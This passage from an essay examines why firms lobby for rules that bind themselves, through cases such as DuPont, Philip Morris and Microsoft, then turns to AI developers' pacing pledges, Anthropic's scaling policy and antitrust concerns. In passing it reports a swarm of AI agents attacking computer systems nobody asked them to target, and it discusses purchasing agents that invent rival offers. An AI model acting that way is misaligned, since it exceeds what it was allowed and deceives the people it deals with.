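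These laws partly cover personal agents. AB 1609 doesn't apply to a private user whose agent asks a landlord about a flat, but the EU law can cover her agent through the company that provides it. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, an agent must disclose that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting. A provider that can't predict whether its agent will interact with people must build in disclosure for every situation where that is reasonably likely. But the duty covers only direct contact, so if the agent drafts a message and the user sends it herself, the landlord may never find out that AI drafted it.

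Foreign sellers come under the EU law if people in the EU use what their systems produce, unless that use is incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised. But a fine would be hard to collect from a small company with no office or assets in Europe, so an Italian insulation seller can't count on an overseas competitor to comply as much as on one in Milan.

Disclosure could even make restraint more of a disadvantage. In Karpus and colleagues' trust game, people were much less willing to return cooperation when they knew it came from an AI. A disclosure law reveals that an agent is a machine without showing whether it is honest, so a restrained agent loses the protection of seeming human and would need a separate certificate to get credit for its restraint.

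An agent can also introduce itself as AI and then invent a rival offer. The 2018 California law doesn't punish this once the bot has identified itself, though the state's general laws on fraud and false advertising may.

Telling people what a bot is trying to do has a larger effect than an AI label alone. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same label along with the bot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. Support for the policy rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other two groups. People in this group also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted heavier penalties for it. A campaign that disclosed this much while its rivals did not would be at a serious disadvantage, which a rule binding all campaigns would remove.

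A general warning may not be enough. In a shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), one group learned beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, which also carried a "Sponsored" label. When the researchers later explained the manipulation in full, sales in that group fell by 5 percentage points, nearly the same drop as in groups that had no warning. Shoppers apparently learned something from the full explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

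A law could require firms to disclose an agent's purpose and main instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that people would then depend on what the firm chose to report, which could be misleading, so they want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. An auditor could compare the published instructions with those the agent actually used, but would still not catch a manager who gave the agent false information while it worked.

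## Why would a firm ask for a rule that binds itself?

Some firms lobby for laws that restrict their own conduct. Suppose the largest seller of AI purchasing agents asks for a law that bans all such agents from inventing rival offers. It says it would like to sell only honest agents but would lose customers to sellers whose agents bluff. If that is true, the firm lacks assurance that its competitors will also sell only honest agents, and the law would provide that assurance.

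But the seller might want the same law because complying would cost its rivals more. Or it might expect a law in any case, and want a mild one in place before a scandal leads to a strict one. American railroads did something similar in the 1880s. They resisted federal regulation until they saw it was inevitable, then worked to shape it in their favour (Barker 2009, *Thank You for Regulating*).

### When a cost helps the firm that pays it

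Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) gave the first formal model of a firm that profits by raising its competitors' costs. In *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, Hviid and Olczak explain that this can work better than selling at a loss to drive a competitor out, because the firm can gain straight away, even if the competitor stays in business.

Suppose the large seller has a million customers, five small sellers have 100,000 each, and every customer brings in $10 of profit a year. A new law requires each seller to pay $2 million a year for an audit. The small sellers would each lose $1 million a year, so they close. If the large seller gains half of their 500,000 customers, it earns an extra $2.5 million, which more than covers its audit. A fee of $2 per customer would also cost the large seller $2 million at first, but it wouldn't force the small sellers to close.

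| Yearly profit | No law | Audit at $2 million per seller | Fee of $2 per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large seller | $10 million | $10.5 million | $8 million |
| Each small seller | $1 million | Closes | $0.8 million |

If the large seller is losing more than $2 million a year to rivals that bluff, and the law would stop those losses, it gains under either the flat charge or the fee per customer. If it is losing nothing to them, it gains only under the flat charge. A legislator could therefore offer the fee per customer and see whether the seller still wants the law.

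A firm that wants a rule for selfish reasons can usually find allies who want it for better ones. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, the economist Yandle (1983) named this pattern after two groups that supported American laws against selling alcohol. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited because the laws shut down their legal competitors.

### Four questions about the firm's conduct

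The three explanations predict different behaviour, though they overlap.

| | Fears being undercut | Wants rivals to pay | Wants a mild rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it meet the standard before it had to? | Where it would lose little business | Often, because it can comply cheaply | Rarely |
| Would it accept a stricter version? | Yes, if all competitors must comply | Yes, if rivals suffer more | No |
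| How did it try to change the text? | To close loopholes and strengthen enforcement | To exempt its own products | To add loopholes and weaken enforcement |
| Who bears the cost? | All competitors alike | Mainly rivals | Hardly anyone |

Early compliance is easy to observe, but it can mislead about why a firm wants a law. A firm that lacks assurance that its rivals will comply may do nothing until there is a law. A firm that complied years ago has already paid to do so, and a law would impose new costs only on its competitors. Lobbying over the text of the law is more informative, because a firm that fears being undercut doesn't want loopholes that its rivals can use.

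A firm that fears being undercut may still care only about money. Only the exemption test, in which the rule binds its rivals but not the firm itself, would show whether it values honesty.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974, two chemists proposed that CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, pledged in 1975 to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

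*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont then urged Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for better evidence. In 1980, after a National Academy of Sciences report predicted that 16% of the ozone would disappear, DuPont helped organise a trade association to oppose wider limits. The company then stopped funding its research on substitutes, because customers wouldn't pay more for them while CFCs were still available.

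DuPont had some reason to fear being undercut. When the United States banned CFCs in aerosols, European firms kept selling them for that purpose, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market.

In September 1986, the year after British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, DuPont backed international limits. Its own scientists had concluded that growing CFC production would do serious damage. Its managers also knew that CFCs were earning little, and substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and face less competition. They needed a law to create that market. Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, found that senior management had stayed much the same, so the change of policy didn't come from new managers with different values.

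DuPont wanted a looser rule than environmental groups and the US Environmental Protection Agency did. It asked for 20 to 30 years to switch away from CFCs instead of the ten they wanted. It supported the 1987 Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC production, partly to avoid a faster American law, and only after US officials had assured it that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage.

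DuPont's later conduct was mixed. In March 1988, less than a week after a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was thinning over the northern hemisphere, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether, though no law required it to. In 1991 it encouraged the US government to move faster. But it also fought limits on HCFCs, substitutes that do less damage to ozone and that it hoped would meet up to 40% of future demand. Small producers, especially in developing countries, lost the most because they couldn't compete in the market for substitutes.

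The prospect of profit seems to explain much of DuPont's shift to supporting a limit on CFCs, though its fear of European competition and its scientists' concern were also real. In 1980, when it had an alarming forecast but no profitable substitute, DuPont resisted a limit. By 1986 it could expect to profit from one, and it gave its support while researchers were still arguing about what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole.

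### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, and other tobacco companies went to the Supreme Court to stop the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from regulating cigarettes, and won in 2000. That same year, Philip Morris began lobbying for a law that would give the FDA this power. Internal documents quoted in *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration* show that tobacco companies were already preparing for regulation in 1999, while they were still fighting it in court.

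Philip Morris was particular about the terms. Barker reports that one draft bill in 2000 would have removed a protection against damages claims under state law. The company's chief lobbyist told congressional staff that Philip Morris would do everything in its power to kill any bill with such a provision.

Talks with health groups broke down in 2003. Philip Morris blamed a last-minute demand that the FDA be able to ban cigarettes. In *Tobacco Bill Negotiations Failed Due to Loopholes Sought by Tobacco Industry*, Myers (2003) replied for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids that health groups had offered to leave that decision to Congress. He objected to other clauses, including one that would have let companies challenge orders to remove harmful substances and one that would have stopped states from restricting local tobacco marketing. The Congressional Research Service (2004) reported that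 both sides supported a new text in 2004. Congress passed a law in June 2009.

The law bans flavours such as strawberry and chocolate but not menthol, and lets the FDA reduce nicotine but not eliminate it. Products already on sale in February 2007 did not need the FDA's approval, while most later ones did. This suited Philip Morris, which sold just over half of all American cigarettes. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) argues that even a perfect law would have helped the company, because regulation tends to preserve the status quo. Lorillard, a competitor, called the bill "the Marlboro Monopoly Act", according to CBS News. Philip Morris said the law would help companies develop less harmful products.

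Philip Morris was also concerned about its image. UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005) reports that in the company's own market research, 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe.

Philip Morris's conduct fits a wish for a mild law that would also protect its lead. Little of it suggests a firm that wanted to hold back but feared being undercut by its rivals. *Hiding in the Shadows* describes how the company worked through trade associations and other businesses to fight ingredient disclosure rules in Massachusetts. Those rules would have bound its competitors too, so that fear doesn't explain its opposition.

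### Microsoft and facial recognition

Microsoft's case for regulating facial recognition was much closer to an assurance argument. In July 2018, Microsoft warned in *Facial recognition technology* that even if some companies changed their practices, "problems will remain if others do not". That December, it called for a "floor of responsibility" in a second post, *Facial recognition*, so that companies wouldn't have to choose between social responsibility and market success. AI developers have since asked for common limits in similar terms.

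Microsoft had already turned down some customers because of risks to human rights, though it did not say how much business it lost. It also adopted six principles without waiting for a law. In one, it promised not to deploy the technology for police surveillance that it believed would endanger democratic freedoms. Others were weaker, such as a promise to "encourage" business customers to notify people and obtain their consent.

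Parts of the law Microsoft proposed were mild. A shop would have to post a clear notice that it used facial recognition, and anyone who then walked in would count as having consented. Microsoft acknowledged that European law already went further. Much of the work, such as posting notices and having people review important decisions, would fall on the organisations that used the technology rather than on Microsoft.

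Another proposal would have required sellers to open their systems to independent tests of accuracy and bias. A month earlier, a government evaluation of 127 algorithms had consistently ranked Microsoft's at or near the top for accuracy. Published comparisons would probably have brought Microsoft more customers.

In 2020 Washington, Microsoft's home state, passed a law governing how state and local agencies use facial recognition. It included several measures the company had proposed, such as outside testing, human review and, in most cases, a warrant for continuous surveillance. Its main sponsor was a state senator who also worked for Microsoft. The law didn't cover private businesses, so it gave companies selling facial recognition to shops no assurance that their competitors would accept the same limits.

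Microsoft turned away customers, which Philip Morris never did. But its proposals would have cost it little and might have helped it compete. A better test of its motives would have been a law that bound every seller and user equally and required shops to get explicit consent from everyone whose face they scanned.

### Which firms back climate laws?

These cases are well known partly because the companies' behaviour was surprising, so they may not be typical. *The Enemy of My Enemy* (Kennard, 2020) looks for a wider pattern in how firms lobbied on a 2009 US bill to cap carbon emissions. It begins with a model of two firms that sell the same product. A climate rule adds to the cost of each unit they make, by a different amount for each firm. A firm's profit is then

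((a − 2 × its own added cost + its rival's added cost) ÷ 3)²

where a is the price at which nobody would buy. If a is 30, each firm earns 100 without a rule. Suppose a rule adds 1 to the cleaner firm's cost per unit and 5 to its rival's. The cleaner firm's profit rises to 121 and its rival's drops to 49. In this model, a firm gains from a rule only if its rival's cost per unit rises more than twice as much as its own.

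The evidence fits the model. Firms whose competitors were likely to face high costs were significantly more likely to lobby for the bill. Firms in the same industry often disagreed. For example, the aluminium producer Alcoa supported the bill, while its competitor Noranda threatened to move to Mexico if it passed. When the House of Representatives approved the bill, manufacturers' shares did worse than expected on average, but in many industries a minority did better.

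Kennard also describes Xcel Energy, a utility that opposed a renewable energy requirement in Colorado in 2004. Xcel then found that the requirement was much harder on its competitors' older gas plants, and by 2007 it was campaigning for a stricter one. Xcel would have passed the test of accepting a tougher rule, though its reason had little to do with restraint.

Firms can also support a rule because it is lenient. *Market responses to global governance* argues that firms under weak domestic regulation can profit from international climate agreements that preserve that regulation. Its main example is European companies that received free carbon permits between 2005 and 2008.

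This research shows that costs help predict which firms support a law. It can't show that their managers care only about costs, because a manager who worries about the climate will also find it easier to persuade her board to support a law that hurts a competitor more than her own firm.

### A selfish request can still produce a useful law

DuPont's scientists may have wanted to protect the ozone layer while its sales managers wanted a market for substitutes. Both could support the same treaty, so it may be a mistake to look for a single motive. Similarly, a law that reliably stops AI agents from lying protects a supplier equally well whether the agents' developer backed it out of principle or to drive small competitors out of business.

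Maxwell and Briscoe recommend that environmental groups look for alliances between "the green and the greedy". The limits on CFCs worked even though DuPont expected to profit from them. Demand for the two main CFCs fell faster than the company had anticipated.

A firm that supports a rule doesn't have to get everything it asks for. Congress taxed the windfall that producers would have made as CFCs became scarce, and restricted HCFCs over DuPont's objections. The 2009 tobacco law gave states more power over marketing, whereas the 2003 draft would have taken it away. The 2009 law also required large picture warnings on cigarette packs, but *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* reports that manufacturers' lawsuits were still delaying them in December 2022.

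A legislator could treat the large seller of purchasing agents the same way, by keeping the ban on invented offers but replacing the flat audit charge with a fee per customer. If the seller then withdrew its support, it had probably wanted the law because the flat charge would drive out smaller competitors. Without that support, the legislator might not have the votes to pass the law, and would have to decide whether honest agents were worth restoring the flat charge and losing five small sellers.

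## What have AI developers done when restraint depended on their rivals?

The companies whose models run most AI agents have also asked for rules on their own conduct. Their requests in 2026 were mostly about how fast and how safely companies build new models, so they are only indirectly relevant to how an agent treats a supplier or a landlord. But they show how firms behave when holding back alone would put any one of them at a disadvantage.

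### A promise to stop

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The company promised stricter safeguards if a model became able, for example, to help someone make a biological weapon, and it promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. These promises applied whatever other developers did.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up that unconditional promise. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

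Anthropic argues that restraining alone (S in the bluffing example) is worse than no one restraining (P), both for the world and for itself. A conditional cooperator would agree, but so would a firm that cared only about money.

In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said that it had been able to put its earlier safeguards in place alone, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of its own. But tests often couldn't show whether a model had become dangerous. Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet passing them didn't show that it was high. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company might not be able to build the safeguards for more powerful models by itself. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest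 standard of security for models "currently not possible".

A lack of assurance explains only part of this. If nobody knows how to keep the most capable spies out, companies still couldn't do it with a guarantee that their rivals were equally careful, though they would lose less by waiting for the technology. If companies can't tell whether their own models have crossed a danger threshold, they will find it even harder to reassure one another about it.

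Anthropic kept its promise while the required safeguards were manageable, then withdrew it before reaching levels where they might not have been. Nobody can know whether it would have stopped if the old promise had required it to.

### Three promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic replaced the old promise with three that depend on what its competitors do. They appear in an appendix to the policy, whose current version took effect on 8 July 2026.

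| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does |
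| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is much better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first two promises use a demanding definition of "highly capable." A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In July, Anthropic clarified that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

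The second promise is close to what a conditional cooperator would promise. It resembles Sen's strict version of the assurance problem, because it applies only if *all* the relevant competitors are careful. If there were four competitors deciding independently, Anthropic would have to be about 97% sure that each was careful to be 90% sure that all of them were.

The first promise may seldom apply. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month to spend on safety, in which case the promise would soon lapse.

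None of the three commits to a delay if competitors are close behind and at least one is careless, which may be the most likely case. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing". It also judges the evidence itself, admits that it will often have too little, and can change the policy with its board's approval. It published four revisions between April and July. Anthropic acknowledges that it would probably be better for third parties to govern all the leading developers.

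### From a staff letter to a White House pact

In a June 2026 blueprint for federal law, OpenAI argued that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI. There were also calls that summer for the industry to slow down together, including one in June for a slowdown that outsiders could verify and a July statement by AI company staff.

On Saturday 12 September, the heads of the largest developers joined in, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). At 10 a.m. Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. An hour later Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, who had stayed out of earlier calls, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12.30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

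Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
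2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Outside evaluators working inside the company could provide assurance, because a rival that doubts Anthropic's word may still believe them.

The third step reflects Amodei's claim that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead, or Chinese projects will overtake them. He later estimated that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If so, even complete trust among the American companies would let them slow down by only about a year at most. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years and would probably require an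 agreement with China.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump described it as "morally binding", so it is another pledge, like those of 2023. Amodei called it "a start". The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

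### The challenge to slow down first

Berkowitz reported that late on 12 September, David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law made them. If they refused, he wrote, their appeals would turn out to be "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control.

Refusing the dare would not have proved him right, because in an assurance game even a firm that would slow down with the others does worse by slowing down alone. But accepting it would be informative, because a firm that only wants to hold its rivals back has little reason to delay its own work.

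Anthropic accepted part of it. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for a federal law and described what Anthropic was already doing. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported two of these steps. Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for the law.

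Anthropic was therefore doing on its own roughly a sixth to a quarter of what it wanted the law to require of everyone. A firm that feared being undercut by rivals might do this, but so might one that wanted credit for restraint while giving up little. The essay came out less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when its reputation with investors mattered a good deal.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where companies are a few months apart. Lifland estimates from his modelling that it would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Both could be right, since Amodei was describing a loss of competitive position and Lifland a gain in safety. Lifland rates the 14-day wait more highly. If kept up, it might delay the full automation of AI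 research by about two weeks, compared with about two months for the wait of 60 to 90 days.

*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. Doing so requires much less of a company than delaying training. Altman had said in September that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public because it had too much safety work to do, but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

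### Critics of Anthropic

Some critics thought Anthropic was asking for too much power, and others thought it was doing too little. Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry should not police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A limit that holds every company to the same pace would help the leader stay ahead. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had been received coolly outside the company.

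CA23 and Lifland both want Anthropic to do more. CA23 thinks its real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it believes it can control, and only then pause and use its lead for safety research. CA23 calls this "deeply flawed", but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Lifland thinks Amodei's November proposals are a step in the right direction but don't go far enough. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement.

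Amodei replies partly by pointing to the content of his proposals. Fortune (2026) quoted him in August as saying that whether regulation helps large companies depends on what it consists of, and that Anthropic tries to "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". The scaling policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance costs. Such rules would be less useful for driving out small competitors, but this doesn't answer Karpf's point about the leader.

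The strongest evidence against Anthropic may be its own lobbying. A draft federal bill that leaked from the company would have overridden state laws. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), Amodei conceded on 7 December that the provision was too broad and that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a complete bill. He denied that the company had abandoned strict regulation and said it would support federal rules that mainly set a minimum standard. Anthropic's lobbying on the bills now being written will be a better test of that claim than his essays.

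### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma at all?

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive companies towards lower safety standards, but he thinks a "Race to the Top" partly counteracts this. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If careful conduct attracted enough staff and customers to cover its cost, companies would not need assurance that their rivals would be careful too. Anthropic's decision to give up its promise to pause suggests that this is not true of every safeguard.

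Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company in the lead draws others into both the race for safety and the race for more powerful AI.

People also disagree about which game developers are playing because they disagree about the danger. Suppose two developers each earn 10 if both pace themselves or both race. If only one races, it earns 15 and the other earns 5. The chance of a catastrophe is 1% if both pace themselves and 11% if at least one races, because the less careful developer determines the risk. The table shows each developer's expected payoff, depending on how much it would lose in a catastrophe.

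| Loss in a catastrophe | Both pace (R) | It races alone (T) | It paces alone (S) | Both race (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 | 9.8 | 12.8 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 9 | 4 | −6 | −1 |

If the loss is zero, the developers gain nothing by slowing down together, so there is no dilemma. If it is 20, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 50, they are in an assurance game, even if each cares only about itself. With a loss of 100, a developer should slow down if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

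An executive who thinks catastrophe is a serious possibility and one who just wants relief from competition can therefore want the same agreement, but only the first would keep to it without enforcement.

The example follows Anthropic's assumption that the most careless developer determines the risk. If each developer that races instead adds five percentage points, making the risk 1%, 6% or 11% when none, one or both race, this is no longer an assurance game. The developers are in a prisoner's dilemma when the loss is below 100, and above 100 each does better by slowing down whatever the other does. Anyone who believes that risks add up this way and are large has good reason to ask Anthropic to pause alone.

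### Why an agreement might be illegal

American antitrust law bans competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Companies that fix prices also face a prisoner's dilemma, since each can gain by undercutting the others, and the law deliberately keeps them in that dilemma to protect their customers. To a customer who pays for the latest model, a joint slowdown by AI developers could look much like price fixing.

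Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported on 20 September that four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the possible harm to paid subscribers. The plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one.

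The lawsuit shows that a company takes a legal risk when it tries to reassure its rivals by publicly pledging to slow down if they do, because a court might treat the pledge as an invitation to collude.

The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect their businesses from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies could sincerely want both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

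The two requests may be consistent, since a company that expected Congress to take years might want a private agreement in the meantime. But a law setting the same limits would also bind companies that refused to sign the agreement, and it would not require companies to agree among themselves.

AI developers may also need less antitrust protection than they asked for. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller argues that existing law already leaves considerable room for joint safety work, with varying degrees of legal protection and oversight. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked several contributors whether coordinating the release of new capabilities is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special treatment. Sharing a method for detecting dangerous behaviour would presumably be easier to defend than agreeing on when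 to release the next model.

### What developers want for agents

Amodei's principles for a federal law cover risk assessment, testing, outside evaluators, a limit on AI that improves itself, and the pace of progress. None would stop an AI purchasing agent from telling a seller about a competing offer that doesn't exist.

Anthropic has addressed laws about agents' conduct mostly indirectly. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that a federal safety law should leave other matters, such as child safety and consumer protection, to the states. That would probably let California keep its bot disclosure laws. Mowshowitz, who wants strict rules for the most powerful models, would give Congress more room to override the states on everyday questions such as content labels.

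Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with every AI law. A motor maker deceived by an agent might then have a claim against the agent's developer, although a court could find the manager who gave the agent false information at fault.

Developers' products are better evidence than their policy papers of whether they will identify their agents to websites. OpenAI had ChatGPT Agent sign its requests to websites, and so took a risk of being blocked that most other developers in the 2025 index of agents had not taken.

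An agreement on agents' honesty should be easier to reach than one on the pace of AI. Nearly all the agents in that index relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so three companies could cover most of the market by training their models to refuse to invent offers. They wouldn't have to delay a product or give up any of their lead over China, and customers would struggle to argue that an agreement not to deceive them had harmed them. Outside evaluators who already work inside a company could check whether it complied. The main difficulty would be users who want their agents to bluff, because they could switch to a developer that hadn't joined.
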